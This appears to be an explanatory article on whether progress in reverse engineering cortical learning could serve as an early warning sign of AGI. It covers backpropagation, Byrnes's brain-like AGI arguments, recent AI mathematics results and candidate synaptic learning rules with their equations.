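# Measuring progress in reverse engineering cortical learning as a warning indicator for AGI

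## What does it mean to reverse engineer cortical learning?

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans most of it is neocortex, which has six layers, and people acquire most of what they know through it, from the look of a friend's face to the grammar of a first language. Nobody has yet established how it does this. Reverse engineering cortical learning means working out the procedure well enough to write it as a computer program. Some researchers think such a program could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done about as broadly as an adult human can, by a route largely independent of today's language models. If they are right, progress in this part of neuroscience could serve as an early sign of AGI, though using it that way requires care about what counts as progress.

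### Synapses and credit assignment

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. If these signals excite it enough, a sharp electrical pulse, or spike, runs down a long fibre called the axon and triggers the release of chemicals that act on the next cells. Each junction between two neurons, called a synapse, either excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and the synapse's strength determines how much a spike in the sending neuron affects the receiving one.

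Those strengths change with experience. Neuroscientists call any lasting change in the brain plasticity, but they usually mean a change in synaptic strength. A lasting strengthening of a synapse is called long-term potentiation (LTP), and a lasting weakening is called long-term depression (LTD). In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that pathways grow stronger with use and weaker without it, an idea that students learn as "neurons that fire together, wire together". A plasticity rule is Hebbian if it depends on the joint activity of the two neurons that the synapse connects.

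Hebb's idea describes when a synapse changes, but not whether the change helps. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child learning to name letters who sees one and says the wrong sound. The fault may lie in synapses in the visual areas, the speech areas, the associative areas between them, or some mixture. Working out which synapses should change, and in which direction, is the problem of credit assignment. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, likens it to finding the moves that decided a game of chess.

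Artificial neural networks solve the problem with backpropagation. A network with three layers of one neuron each (input, hidden and output) is enough to show how. Each connection has a weight, the artificial counterpart of a synapse's strength. If the input is 1, the weight from input to hidden is 0.5, and the weight from hidden to output is 0.8, then the hidden neuron's activity is 0.5 and the output is 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the output is too low by 0.6. Backpropagation passes this error back to the hidden neuron, multiplying it by the connection's weight, so the hidden neuron's error is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Each weight then changes by the error of the neuron it leads to, times the activity of the neuron it comes from, times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.548 and 0.83, and the network's next output is about 0.455. Thousands of repetitions over many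 examples reduce the error further.

With many neurons in each layer, the same procedure reads

$$\Delta W_l = \eta\,\delta_{l+1}\,x_l^{\top}, \qquad \delta_l = f'(a_l)\odot\left(W_l^{\top}\delta_{l+1}\right)$$

Here $x_l$ holds the activities in layer $l$, $W_l$ the weights from that layer to the next, $\delta_l$ the errors and $\eta$ the step size. $f'(a_l)$ is the slope of each neuron's response to its total input $a_l$, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A hidden neuron's error is the sum of the errors of the neurons it feeds, each weighted by the hidden neuron's connection to that neuron. The resulting changes move the weights in the direction that reduces the total error fastest.

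The calculation of 0.48 shows why this procedure looks biologically strange. To adjust the connection into the hidden neuron, it needed the weight of a different connection further along. A real synapse seems to have only local signals, such as the activity of the two cells it joins. Whittington and Bogacz add that the errors travel back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, and that real neurons send spikes where artificial ones send continuous numbers. They also review models that avoid many of these problems, so few specialists now treat them as proof that the brain could not learn this way. But it is still not known how the brain adjusts "the right parameters in the right neurons" (Galloni, Peddada and colleagues, 2025, *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*).

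### Rule, algorithm and content

"How the brain learns" can mean three things, and a finding about one may provide little information about the others. A learning rule specifies how one synapse changes strength, given the signals that reach it. A learning algorithm is the whole procedure: the rule, the architecture (which neurons connect to which), the training signals and the timing. Learned content is what the algorithm produces, such as the synapse strengths of an adult brain or the weights of a trained network.

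An experiment by Galloni and colleagues shows that a learning rule can fall far short of a learning algorithm. They built a three-layer network with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons to classify images of handwritten digits. When trained with backpropagation, it did about as well as a standard network. They then trained the layers with a Hebbian rule that held each neuron's total synaptic strength constant, and sent no signals from higher layers to lower ones. The hidden neurons became selective, but the patterns they responded to varied little and tended towards the average image of a digit, and the network classified digits poorly.

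Yet Hebbian changes can also closely approximate backpropagation. In the predictive coding networks that Whittington and Bogacz describe, each weight again changes according to the activity on its two sides, but the surrounding circuit contains additional neurons whose activity represents the errors. Conversely, Galloni and colleagues found that their proposed algorithm worked with several different plasticity rules. A laboratory could therefore establish exactly how a cortical synapse changes without determining which learning algorithm the cortex uses.

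A learning algorithm can be much smaller than the content it learns. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Its makers can inspect every weight and still cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog. As of 2019, networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were hard to compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the complexity of the world the network learns from. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. Anything that knows these facts has to store them, because no short formula can generate them.

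Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are the same in this respect, and that neuroscientists would do better to ask how the brain "learns to work" than how it works. One of their arguments is that the genome is too small to specify an adult brain synapse by synapse. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it redundant, while the brain has 100 trillion connections, which is roughly 17,000 synapses for every bit. But this bound is loose, because a 750-megabyte program would be enormous, and Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody knows how much the non-coding DNA contributes. The argument gives good reason to think the learning algorithm is far smaller than the learned content, but not that it is small enough to find soon.

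The analogy also depends on the hypothesis of learning from scratch, which is that the cortex starts life with no useful content and acquires it through a learning algorithm. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* presents a version from Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which is like a network that starts from random weights, and a steering subsystem, which is largely innate. If evolution built much of the cortex's content into it, the recipe is longer and the comparison with 100 lines of code is less accurate.

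Some researchers are more hopeful about content. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a trained network should have some description shorter than a full list of its weights, and that a brain should too. That may well be true, but building a learning machine doesn't require such a description, and engineers already train artificial networks without one.

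### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists usually use a scheme from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, to approach questions such as how to tell whether the algorithm has been found. In 1976, Marr and Poggio proposed four levels of description for the nervous system in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. The version in common use has three. The computational level describes what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it follows, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

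Marr (1982), in *Vision*, used the fast Fourier transform, a procedure for splitting a signal into its frequencies, to show why the levels matter. Splitting the signal belongs to the computational level, the fast Fourier transform is one algorithm for doing it, and the transistors of an IBM 370 are one implementation. Marr saw no point in explaining the transform through the transistors, just as nobody could explain flight by studying only feathers.

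*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) turns the levels into three tests for a theory of cortical learning. The theory must approximate a general-purpose learning method known to scale to human-level intelligence, and O'Reilly thinks only backpropagation qualifies. It must also run on circuits that anatomists have already found in the neocortex and its partner structures, and explain the chemistry that strengthens or weakens each synapse. O'Reilly concludes that only O'Reilly's own theory passes all three tests, and calls this conclusion "deliberately provocative". So far this is a proponent's assessment, but the tests are useful whether or not one accepts it.

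They also require more than an engineer needs. A program has no synaptic chemistry, so an account at the computational and algorithmic levels would be enough to write one. Byrnes argues this in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, using the example of a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Decades of recording and modelling have not fully explained how those neurons produce the rhythm, but a programmer can produce one with a single line of Python. Byrnes expects that any useful circuit in the neocortex, however complicated its mechanism, will also have an understandable account of what it does for the animal, and that ordinary code can do the same thing.

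Byrnes offers this argument as an intuition, and the lobster example makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. People can recognise a rhythm from outside and already know how to make one. They can also see from outside that the cortex learns well, but this does not tell them how to write code that learns as well. The argument does explain why informed people give such different estimates of the difficulty. A neuroscientist who expects the work to take centuries may be thinking of all three levels for every circuit in the brain, while someone who expects decades may be thinking of the upper two levels for learning alone.

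Complete data would not settle what counts as reverse engineering cortical learning either. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses what it would mean to understand a network if we had its full connectivity, the activity of every neuron, the plasticity rule and the entire history of training. Engineers already have all of this for artificial networks, and they still disagree about what it means to understand one. For anyone watching for AGI, a simpler test is enough: whether someone can write a program that learns the kinds of things the cortex learns, about as well, and for the same reasons.

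### Emulation and neuromorphic chips

Reverse engineering cortical learning differs from whole brain emulation, which aims to reproduce the working of one particular brain, including what it has learned, in a computer model built from a scan. In principle, a team could emulate a brain without understanding its learning algorithm, by measuring and simulating every relevant part, though Byrnes doubts that this would work in practice (*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*). An emulated person would begin with the original person's memories, whereas a program built on the cortex's learning algorithm would begin with none and learn from whatever data and reward function (the part that scores what happens as good or bad) its builders supplied. Byrnes makes the same distinction in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, which defines brain-like AGI by the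 algorithmic ingredients it shares with human intelligence, explicitly excludes emulation, and does not require spikes or dendrites.

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons in hardware, often with circuits that send spikes. Much of their appeal is energy efficiency, since the brain runs on about 20 watts. But these chips can run networks trained with backpropagation, and a cortical algorithm could run on ordinary processors, so the arrival of better chips is poor evidence that anybody has the algorithm. They might make a brain-derived system cheaper to run. One reader of Byrnes's post objected that brain-like systems would eventually need spiking hardware to be affordable. Byrnes replied that a computer could use some 10,000 times as much energy as a brain, or about 200 kilowatts, before its electricity cost as much per hour as a worker on the local minimum wage. The term "neuromorphic computing"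 can mislead, because Quanta Magazine and others also use it for software that borrows principles from the brain.

### Warning indicators and benchmarks

A warning indicator is a measurable sign that comes before the event it warns of. For example, health agencies measure virus levels in sewage because they can rise before hospital admissions do. Most attempts to track AI rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to score a system. When one family of systems improves year after year, forecasters can plot its scores and extend the line, and they have plenty of scores for language models. But a benchmark can't score an algorithm that nobody has written yet. Neuroscientists could make progress for decades before such an algorithm received its first score, and by then it would already work.

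Any earlier sign has to come from experiments on synapses, maps of circuits, and small networks that learn by brain-like methods. This evidence is harder to interpret than a score because it has no common scale, and researchers can confidently announce a result well before the field agrees on it. An observer therefore needs milestones, which are checkable results that should change the estimate of how close the field is to finding the algorithm. A map of one adult brain's synapses is mostly a record of content, so by itself it should change the estimate only a little. A firmly established plasticity rule should change it more. The result to watch for most closely is a demonstration of how information about errors reaches the right synapses across several layers of cortex, because a rule for single synapses leaves out that part of the algorithm.

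## Could an algorithm taken from the brain lead to AGI?

Steven Byrnes makes the fullest argument that an algorithm taken from the brain could lead to AGI. Byrnes thinks that most of the brain learns from scratch, that the whole cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is probably simple enough for people to find.

### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger and body temperature, among other things.

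Even if the cortex learns from scratch, genes still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. Byrnes allows that 50,000 parts of the cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch. The hypothesis alone therefore doesn't make reverse engineering the cortex manageable, because researchers might have to work out 50,000 algorithms.

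The evidence for the hypothesis is patchy. If the cortex starts out useless, any adaptive behavior that a newborn hasn't learned must come from elsewhere in the brain. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music produce the same response. Experiments on older infants are also hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already spent about 4 million seconds awake, which is plenty of time to have learned something.

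Byrnes also points to wiring that looks random. In several parts of the brain, very small neurons called granule cells combine incoming signals in many different ways, and which cell receives which signals seems to be random at the finest scale. Genetically identical fruit flies, for example, have different connections in a structure that does a similar job. Genes cannot specify in advance what to do with a randomly mixed signal, so whatever receives it has to learn. This argument fits the cerebellum, with its 50 billion granule cells, better than the cortex, where only some areas have them.

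Byrnes's own confidence comes mostly from years of assuming the hypothesis while trying to explain facts about psychology and the brain. Byrnes reports that this kept leading to good explanations. Other people can judge those explanations, but a flexible enough framework can explain a great deal without being true. It is also unclear how many neuroscientists agree. Byrnes thinks most have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, and a veteran of the field whom Byrnes asked for an up-to-date reference suggested a book from 25 years earlier.

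### One simple algorithm?

According to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm, and areas do different jobs because they receive different inputs and training signals. This would rule out the 50,000 algorithms. Byrnes compares the cortex's algorithm to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which engineers can train to produce text, images, music or robot commands. The two hypotheses support each other. If vision and language use the same algorithm, it is hard to see how they could differ so much except through learning.

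Some of the evidence that the cortex uses a single learning algorithm comes from people born blind, who use their visual cortex for things other than vision. Byrnes's *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* reports this from a talk by Hawkins, a technologist who develops theories of the neocortex. Hawkins also mentioned an old experiment in which a scientist connected an animal's optic nerve to a different part of the cortex, and the animal could apparently see. The layers of the cortex also suggest a single algorithm, because some regions have three and others six, with a fairly continuous gradation between them. A learning algorithm can change gradually like this as its settings change, whereas nobody could turn a sorting program into a logic-puzzle solver through small steps that each produce something useful.

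*How uniform is the neocortex?*, a post on AGI timelines, describes the rival view that cortical regions do fundamentally different things and that evolution added these abilities over hundreds of millions of years. The evidence from blindness counts against a strict version of that view, because it shows that a patch of cortex can take on a function it did not evolve for. It does not show that all patches use one algorithm, since a family of related algorithms might be just as adaptable. Byrnes makes the practical claim that anyone who really understood how one area of the neocortex works would be well on the way to understanding the others. This claim is weaker than strict uniformity and easier to defend.

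Byrnes says that the rest of the case holds even if uniformity is false, because there is a separate reason to expect simplicity. Human brains invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing our ancestors had to deal with. He argues that an algorithm that can do that must rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things, and he cannot see how an intricate machine full of special-purpose parts could do it. Byrnes acknowledges in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that many neuroscientists do picture the brain as such a machine and expect that changing any major part would make it fail.

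Language models are good evidence for Byrnes's view here, even though he doubts they can become AGI. Fairly simple training procedures have produced systems that write software and prove theorems nobody built them to prove. But an algorithm can be simple and still take a long time to find. Researchers built the first neural networks in the 1950s but did not develop the transformer until 2017, although a student can now write one in an afternoon.

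The cortex's complicated architecture is a further difficulty. One widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 areas, and the connections between them are far from random. Byrnes answers that engineers can copy the wiring from the neuroscience literature, and that much of it is probably unnecessary anyway. Some infants recover fully from brain damage, and some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum. These cases suggest that the cerebellum is optional, but they are weaker evidence about the cortex, because a child who recovers from an injury still has much normally wired cortex left.

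### The other two tasks and the timeline

Byrnes divides building brain-like AGI into three tasks, the largest of which is finding the algorithms of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Byrnes thinks finding them could take 5, 20 or 100 years, and objects mainly to people who are sure it will take centuries.

The next task is to build a substitute for the brainstem and hypothalamus. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that it would need to do only a small part of what those structures do. A system that starts out knowing nothing needs some reason to explore, so its reward function would probably have to include a form of curiosity. Curiosity alone might leave it absorbed in the shapes of clouds, so it may also need a push to attend to people and language, which a simple speech detector could supply. The human brainstem seems to do something similar by drawing newborns' attention to faces.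 The builder could leave out goosebumps, vomiting and the fear of spiders. In Byrnes's view, the builder could also leave out the social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths lack some of them and are still generally intelligent. That omission is a large part of why Byrnes considers such systems dangerous. A competent researcher might get this part right after a couple of tries, or it might prove very hard.

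The last task is the engineering work of making the algorithm run efficiently on many chips, fixing what goes wrong and training the system. Byrnes expects this to add only a couple of years.

Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI "between 5 and 25 years from now", which from January 2026 means roughly 2031 to 2051. He adds that it could take more than 25 years or fewer than 5, and follows this with "Shrug". In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), which announced the revision, he jokes that he would bet at even odds that it will arrive in "between zero and infinity years".

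The range was not calculated from the three tasks and should not be used as if it were. Byrnes gives no rate of progress and no list of what remains to be discovered, so a surprising result in neuroscience would not move the dates by any definite amount. The argument does support the conclusion that confident predictions of centuries-long timelines are unjustified, since they usually rest on the complexity of the whole brain.

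### Innate modules, evolutionary pretraining and bodies

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and they would probably reject the premise that the cortex begins with no useful content. Byrnes once found this objection somewhat persuasive. In his post on Hawkins's talk, he remarks that uniformity seems "slightly at odds" with human instincts for physics, biology and language, and asks where in the brain these instincts could be if not in the neocortex.

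Byrnes's answer now is that the steering subsystem contains the innate part. A mouse, for instance, runs from a dark shape that expands overhead because its brainstem has a bird detector wired directly to a circuit for running away. An instinct can also guide learning without containing the finished skill. A bird might hatch with a brainstem that can tell a good song from a bad one but doesn't encode how to sing, and a learning algorithm could then find the song by trial and error. We would rightly call that song innate even though the bird learned it.

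This accounts well for fears and for abilities that need only a nudge towards the right examples. Byrnes adds that the genome could not connect an escape reflex to the visual cortex, because it could not specify which neurons will come to represent birds. But that argument assumes that evolution did not wire any of the visual cortex in advance, which is the point in dispute. If it had, the genome could specify where to make the connection.

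Grammar and intuitive physics are harder cases, since it is not obvious what signal from the brainstem would teach them, though perhaps none is needed. Language models learn grammar by predicting text, with no grammar module, although they need far more text than any child hears. This weakens the case that people must have such a module, and it matters even more for AGI. Even if the evolutionary psychologists are right about people, an engineer could still try to make up for the missing modules with extra training data, though the system would learn less efficiently than a child does.

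Others compare evolution to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, so that the cortex resembles a network that arrives already trained and then adapts. Byrnes disagrees, and in a footnote prefers a picture with two separate pathways, one innate and one that learns. In fruit flies, smell signals travel to one structure that learns and to another that drives innate reactions, and a roundworm has a similar arrangement. This is suggestive, but a separate innate pathway doesn't mean that the learning pathway starts out empty. A better reply is that the genome is too small to specify a fully trained cortex. But it could still hold a useful head start, which is all that the milder versions of the pretraining view require.

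Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Byrnes mentions the Irish writer Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who had quadriplegia from birth and became an acclaimed author and poet. Nolan's life shows that a person can become highly intelligent with very little voluntary movement, but not that bodies are irrelevant, because he could see, hear and feel, and his brain had evolved to run a body. Byrnes also gives a stronger, more general reply, which is that programmers can supply a virtual body, a robot or simulated hormones if some aspect of having a body turns out to be essential. Embodiment could still make training slow, though not impossible, because a robot that has to learn by handling real objects cannot practise a thousand times faster than a child.

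Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or “Hold your Horses”* raises a broader doubt by observing that people have long used the most advanced technology of their day as a metaphor for the brain, beginning with Descartes and hydraulics. This is a fair reason not to assume that a cortex is like a neural network. But Byrnes's claims are specific enough to test, for instance by looking for a cortical circuit that produces a useful behaviour before the animal could have learned it.

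### Can language models go beyond what people know?

This leaves open whether anyone will need the brain's algorithm to build AGI. Byrnes thinks so, arguing that language models get most of their ability from imitating text that people wrote and therefore cannot really work things out "beyond the human distribution" as human societies have done. The announcement of the revised series gives the test of founding a company and building it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help, which the models of January 2026 could not come close to passing.

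Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* makes the technical case, which concerns continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines this as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A person's synapses keep changing, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, and the only new information it can use during a conversation is the text in its context window.

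In the discussion below the post, Byrnes describes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. To choose each new word or part of a word, the model sends the text through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and this chain may have more steps than the model has layers. The model can write notes for itself, but it has to process the notes in the same limited number of steps. A student with the same books would take weeks or months to learn the material, and the student's brain would change along the way.

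Another participant replied that a model could get around the limit by writing good notes. It might write an explanation of matrices that its early layers can absorb quickly, then use it to write the next one, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) could make it better at this. Another commenter cited Sakana AI's work on networks that turn a document directly into changes to a model's weights. Byrnes did not accept that this counts as real continual learning. But Byrnes left outside the post's scope the question of whether engineers could get the same result by wrapping a model in code that gathers new material and retrains it. This omission matters because an AI company wouldn't care which part of the system did the learning.

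Byrnes also argued that language models had not been producing useful new concepts in mathematics. Two results announced in 2026 make that claim much harder to defend. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

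In October, OpenAI released 372 more results, which the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *The Mathocalypse*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called the construction "alien craziness". Another result is a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, which uses what Aaronson calls a completely different approach.

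In November, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem from the late 1970s about the limits of algebraic computation. The two proofs establish different bounds, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

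Language models do go beyond what people know in mathematics, so Byrnes's broad claim is wrong there. A narrower version may still be true. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, stresses that people gave the systems both the problems and the history of human work on them. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to that of two mathematicians working on related equations, although OpenAI said that its model had solved the related Euler problem by totally different means. The systems started from mature fields whose definitions and theorems were already in their training data, so none of these results is equivalent to the linear algebra experiment. Programs can also check proofs but not plans for a company, so mathematics offers unusually clear feedback.

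Defenders of Byrnes's view should be careful about relying on these distinctions. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name a feat that would change their minds, see AI achieve it, and name another. Moshkovitz's description of a completely new code is at least a strong sign that models can invent concepts, and mathematicians may need years to work out how deep the new ideas go. An advantage of the thought experiment is that Byrnes stated the prediction in advance. Removing every trace of linear algebra from the training data would take a lot of work, but a lab could run the same test on a smaller field.

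### Whether the route still matters

If language models lead to AGI first, findings about the cortex will no longer give warning of its arrival. They might still show that a different kind of AI is coming, perhaps one that learns from far less data, and alignment methods that worked on language models might not work on it. But by then AI systems would probably be doing much of the neuroscience, so the pace of human research would be a poor guide to when this new kind of AI would arrive.

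The models might also find the brain's algorithm on the way. Inventing algorithms is close to what they did this autumn, when they found faster methods for several classic problems in computing. Establishing what the cortex does would be slower, since it needs experiments on living tissue and there is no equivalent of the Lean proof checker to confirm the answer. A company that only wanted a better learning algorithm could skip that step, have AI systems produce thousands of variants of ideas from neuroscience, and keep whichever learned best. The result might also be a hybrid. In the comments on Byrnes's *Foom and doom 1*, one reader argued that a new approach could build on language models even if they prove insufficient alone. The same discussion includes the possibility of training a brain-like system partly by imitation, which might make its arrival less sudden. Outside observers could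 miss the decisive work, because it could happen inside a company and never appear in a neuroscience journal.

The remaining possibility is that language models stall. Sceptics often add that AGI must then be far away, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it is sixteen. The chance of a wait no longer than $s$ years, when $t$ years have passed since the last such advance, is

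$$P(\text{wait} \le s) = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

which reaches one half when $s = t$ and one quarter when $s = t/3$. That gives Alexander's figures of a 25% chance within about three years for an advance like the transformer, and within about five for one like deep learning.

The formula's only input is the date of the last breakthrough, so the answer depends heavily on which breakthrough one picks. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the long written reasoning that models began to use in 2024, and starting from there would make the median wait two years. The estimate also covers new approaches of every kind, so the chance of one taken from the brain must be lower. Still, the calculation shows that even if language models stall, the claim that AGI is decades away needs a separate argument.

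Alexander's more useful point is that AI companies have little reason to gamble on anything else while larger models keep giving better results. If the improvement stopped, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies tried out existing proposals. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up to the necessary scale, and they now have the chips. After this autumn, a stall looks less likely than it did when Byrnes revised the series in January, but it is the case in which neuroscience would matter most. A cortical algorithm could be among the proposals companies tried only if somebody had already described it precisely enough to train a large network with it. Neuroscientists have published several candidates for its central part, the learning rule, including O'Reilly's, in which the cortex approximates backpropagation.

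## What learning rules might the cortex use?

The candidate rules differ mainly in whether and how information about a mistake reaches a synapse. The simplest rules use no such information. Others broadcast a single signal to many neurons at once. A third group gives each neuron its own signal, as backpropagation does, and many theorists have tried to reproduce backpropagation with biological mechanisms.

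### The weight transport problem

In the three-neuron example of backpropagation, the hidden neuron's error was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, where 0.8 is the strength of the connection from the hidden neuron to the output neuron. A computer program can look up the 0.8, but a brain can't, because a synapse carries signals in only one direction. This is called the weight transport problem. The error would have to return along a different axon, through a different synapse that also had a strength of 0.8, and whenever learning changed one synapse, something would have to change the other to match. According to Whittington and Bogacz, cortical neurons connect to each other in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always.

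One solution is to stop requiring a match. In a method called feedback alignment, errors return through fixed random weights $B_l$:

$$\delta_l = f'(a_l)\odot\left(B_l\,\delta_{l+1}\right)$$

If the return connection in the example had a strength of 0.3, the hidden neuron's error would be 0.18. This is too small but has the right sign, so the weight still moves in a useful direction. When the sign is wrong, learning goes badly at first, but the forward weights tend to come to partly agree with the feedback weights. Networks trained this way can classify images well, though Whittington and Bogacz report some remaining concern. Another method, named after Kolen and Pollack, changes the forward and return connections by equal amounts while both slowly decay, so any initial difference between them fades.

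Weight transport is therefore less of an obstacle than it once seemed. A theory of cortical learning still has to explain where the errors come from and how a neuron can use them without confusing them with its ordinary input.

### Hebbian and spike-timing rules

The basic Hebbian rule needs only the activity $x$ of the sending neuron and $y$ of the receiving neuron:

$$\Delta W = \eta\,x\,y$$

Firing rates are never negative, so this rule can only strengthen synapses, which makes the neurons more active and strengthens the synapses further. The BCM rule, which Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro published in 1982, adds a threshold $\theta$ that rises when the receiving neuron has been very active:

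$$\Delta W = \eta\,x\,y\,(y-\theta)$$

Activity below the threshold weakens the synapse, and activity above the threshold strengthens it. This roughly fits the evidence that a little calcium entering the receiving side of a synapse leads to long-term depression (LTD) and a lot leads to long-term potentiation (LTP).

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) depends on the order of individual spikes. If $\Delta t$ is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's, then

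$$\Delta W = \begin{cases} A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \Delta t>0\\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \Delta t<0\end{cases}$$

A synapse grows stronger when its input arrives just before the neuron fires, because that input may have helped to cause the spike, and weakens when the input arrives just after, too late to have helped. The constants $A$ set the size of the change, and the constants $\tau$, in milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must be.

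Madar, Milstein and colleagues, in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, write that the main weaknesses of STDP are that it takes many pairings to have much effect, cannot by itself link events that are seconds apart, and has no explicit mechanism for credit assignment. O'Reilly calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" for training a network with many layers, because it detects which things occur together whether or not this helps with any task. O'Reilly adds that the neat STDP curve came from isolated pairs of spikes, with one second between pairs, and does not generally hold for realistic firing.

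STDP could still be one component of a more powerful algorithm. Suppose the receiving neuron's firing rate is rising when an input spike arrives. More of its spikes will then come after the input than before it, so the synapse will strengthen on average. Whittington and Bogacz show that STDP can in this way approximate

$$\Delta W = \eta\,x\,\frac{dy}{dt}$$

If feedback gradually pushes $y$ towards the correct value, the rate of change of $y$ is proportional to the error, and the synapse changes as backpropagation would require. This "continuous update" model needs a control signal to switch plasticity off while the network is still making its prediction.

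### Rules with a reward signal

Three-factor rules add a signal $M$, such as the chemical dopamine, that reaches many synapses together. Recent joint activity leaves a temporary mark at each synapse, called an eligibility trace ($e$), and the synapse changes only if the signal arrives before the trace has faded:

$$\tau_e\frac{de}{dt} = -e + x\,y, \qquad \Delta W = \eta\,M\,e$$

In many versions, $M$ is the reward received minus the reward expected. When an animal finds food, the rule can strengthen synapses that were active a few seconds earlier, which neither Hebbian rule can do alone.

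The weakness of a global reward signal is that every synapse receives the same number. If a million synapses vary a little and the reward goes up, the contribution of any one of them is hard to separate from the effects of the others. Averaging over many attempts can recover it, but larger networks need more attempts. Whittington and Bogacz report that learning in such models is slow and does not scale with network size. A reward signal may still determine what is worth learning, while a more precise mechanism assigns credit to individual synapses.

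### Predictive coding with error neurons

In predictive coding, each ordinary neuron has a partner that represents its error. Leaving out the response function $f$ for simplicity, the error is the neuron's activity minus the activity that the previous layer predicts for it:

$$\varepsilon_l = x_l - W_{l-1}x_{l-1}$$

The ordinary neurons then adjust until the error in their own layer balances the errors fed back from the next one, and only then do the weights change:

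$$\frac{dx_l}{dt} = -\varepsilon_l + W_l^{\top}\varepsilon_{l+1}, \qquad \Delta W_l = \eta\,\varepsilon_{l+1}\,x_l^{\top}$$

When the activity stops changing, $\varepsilon_l = W_l^{\top}\varepsilon_{l+1}$, which is the formula backpropagation uses for its errors.

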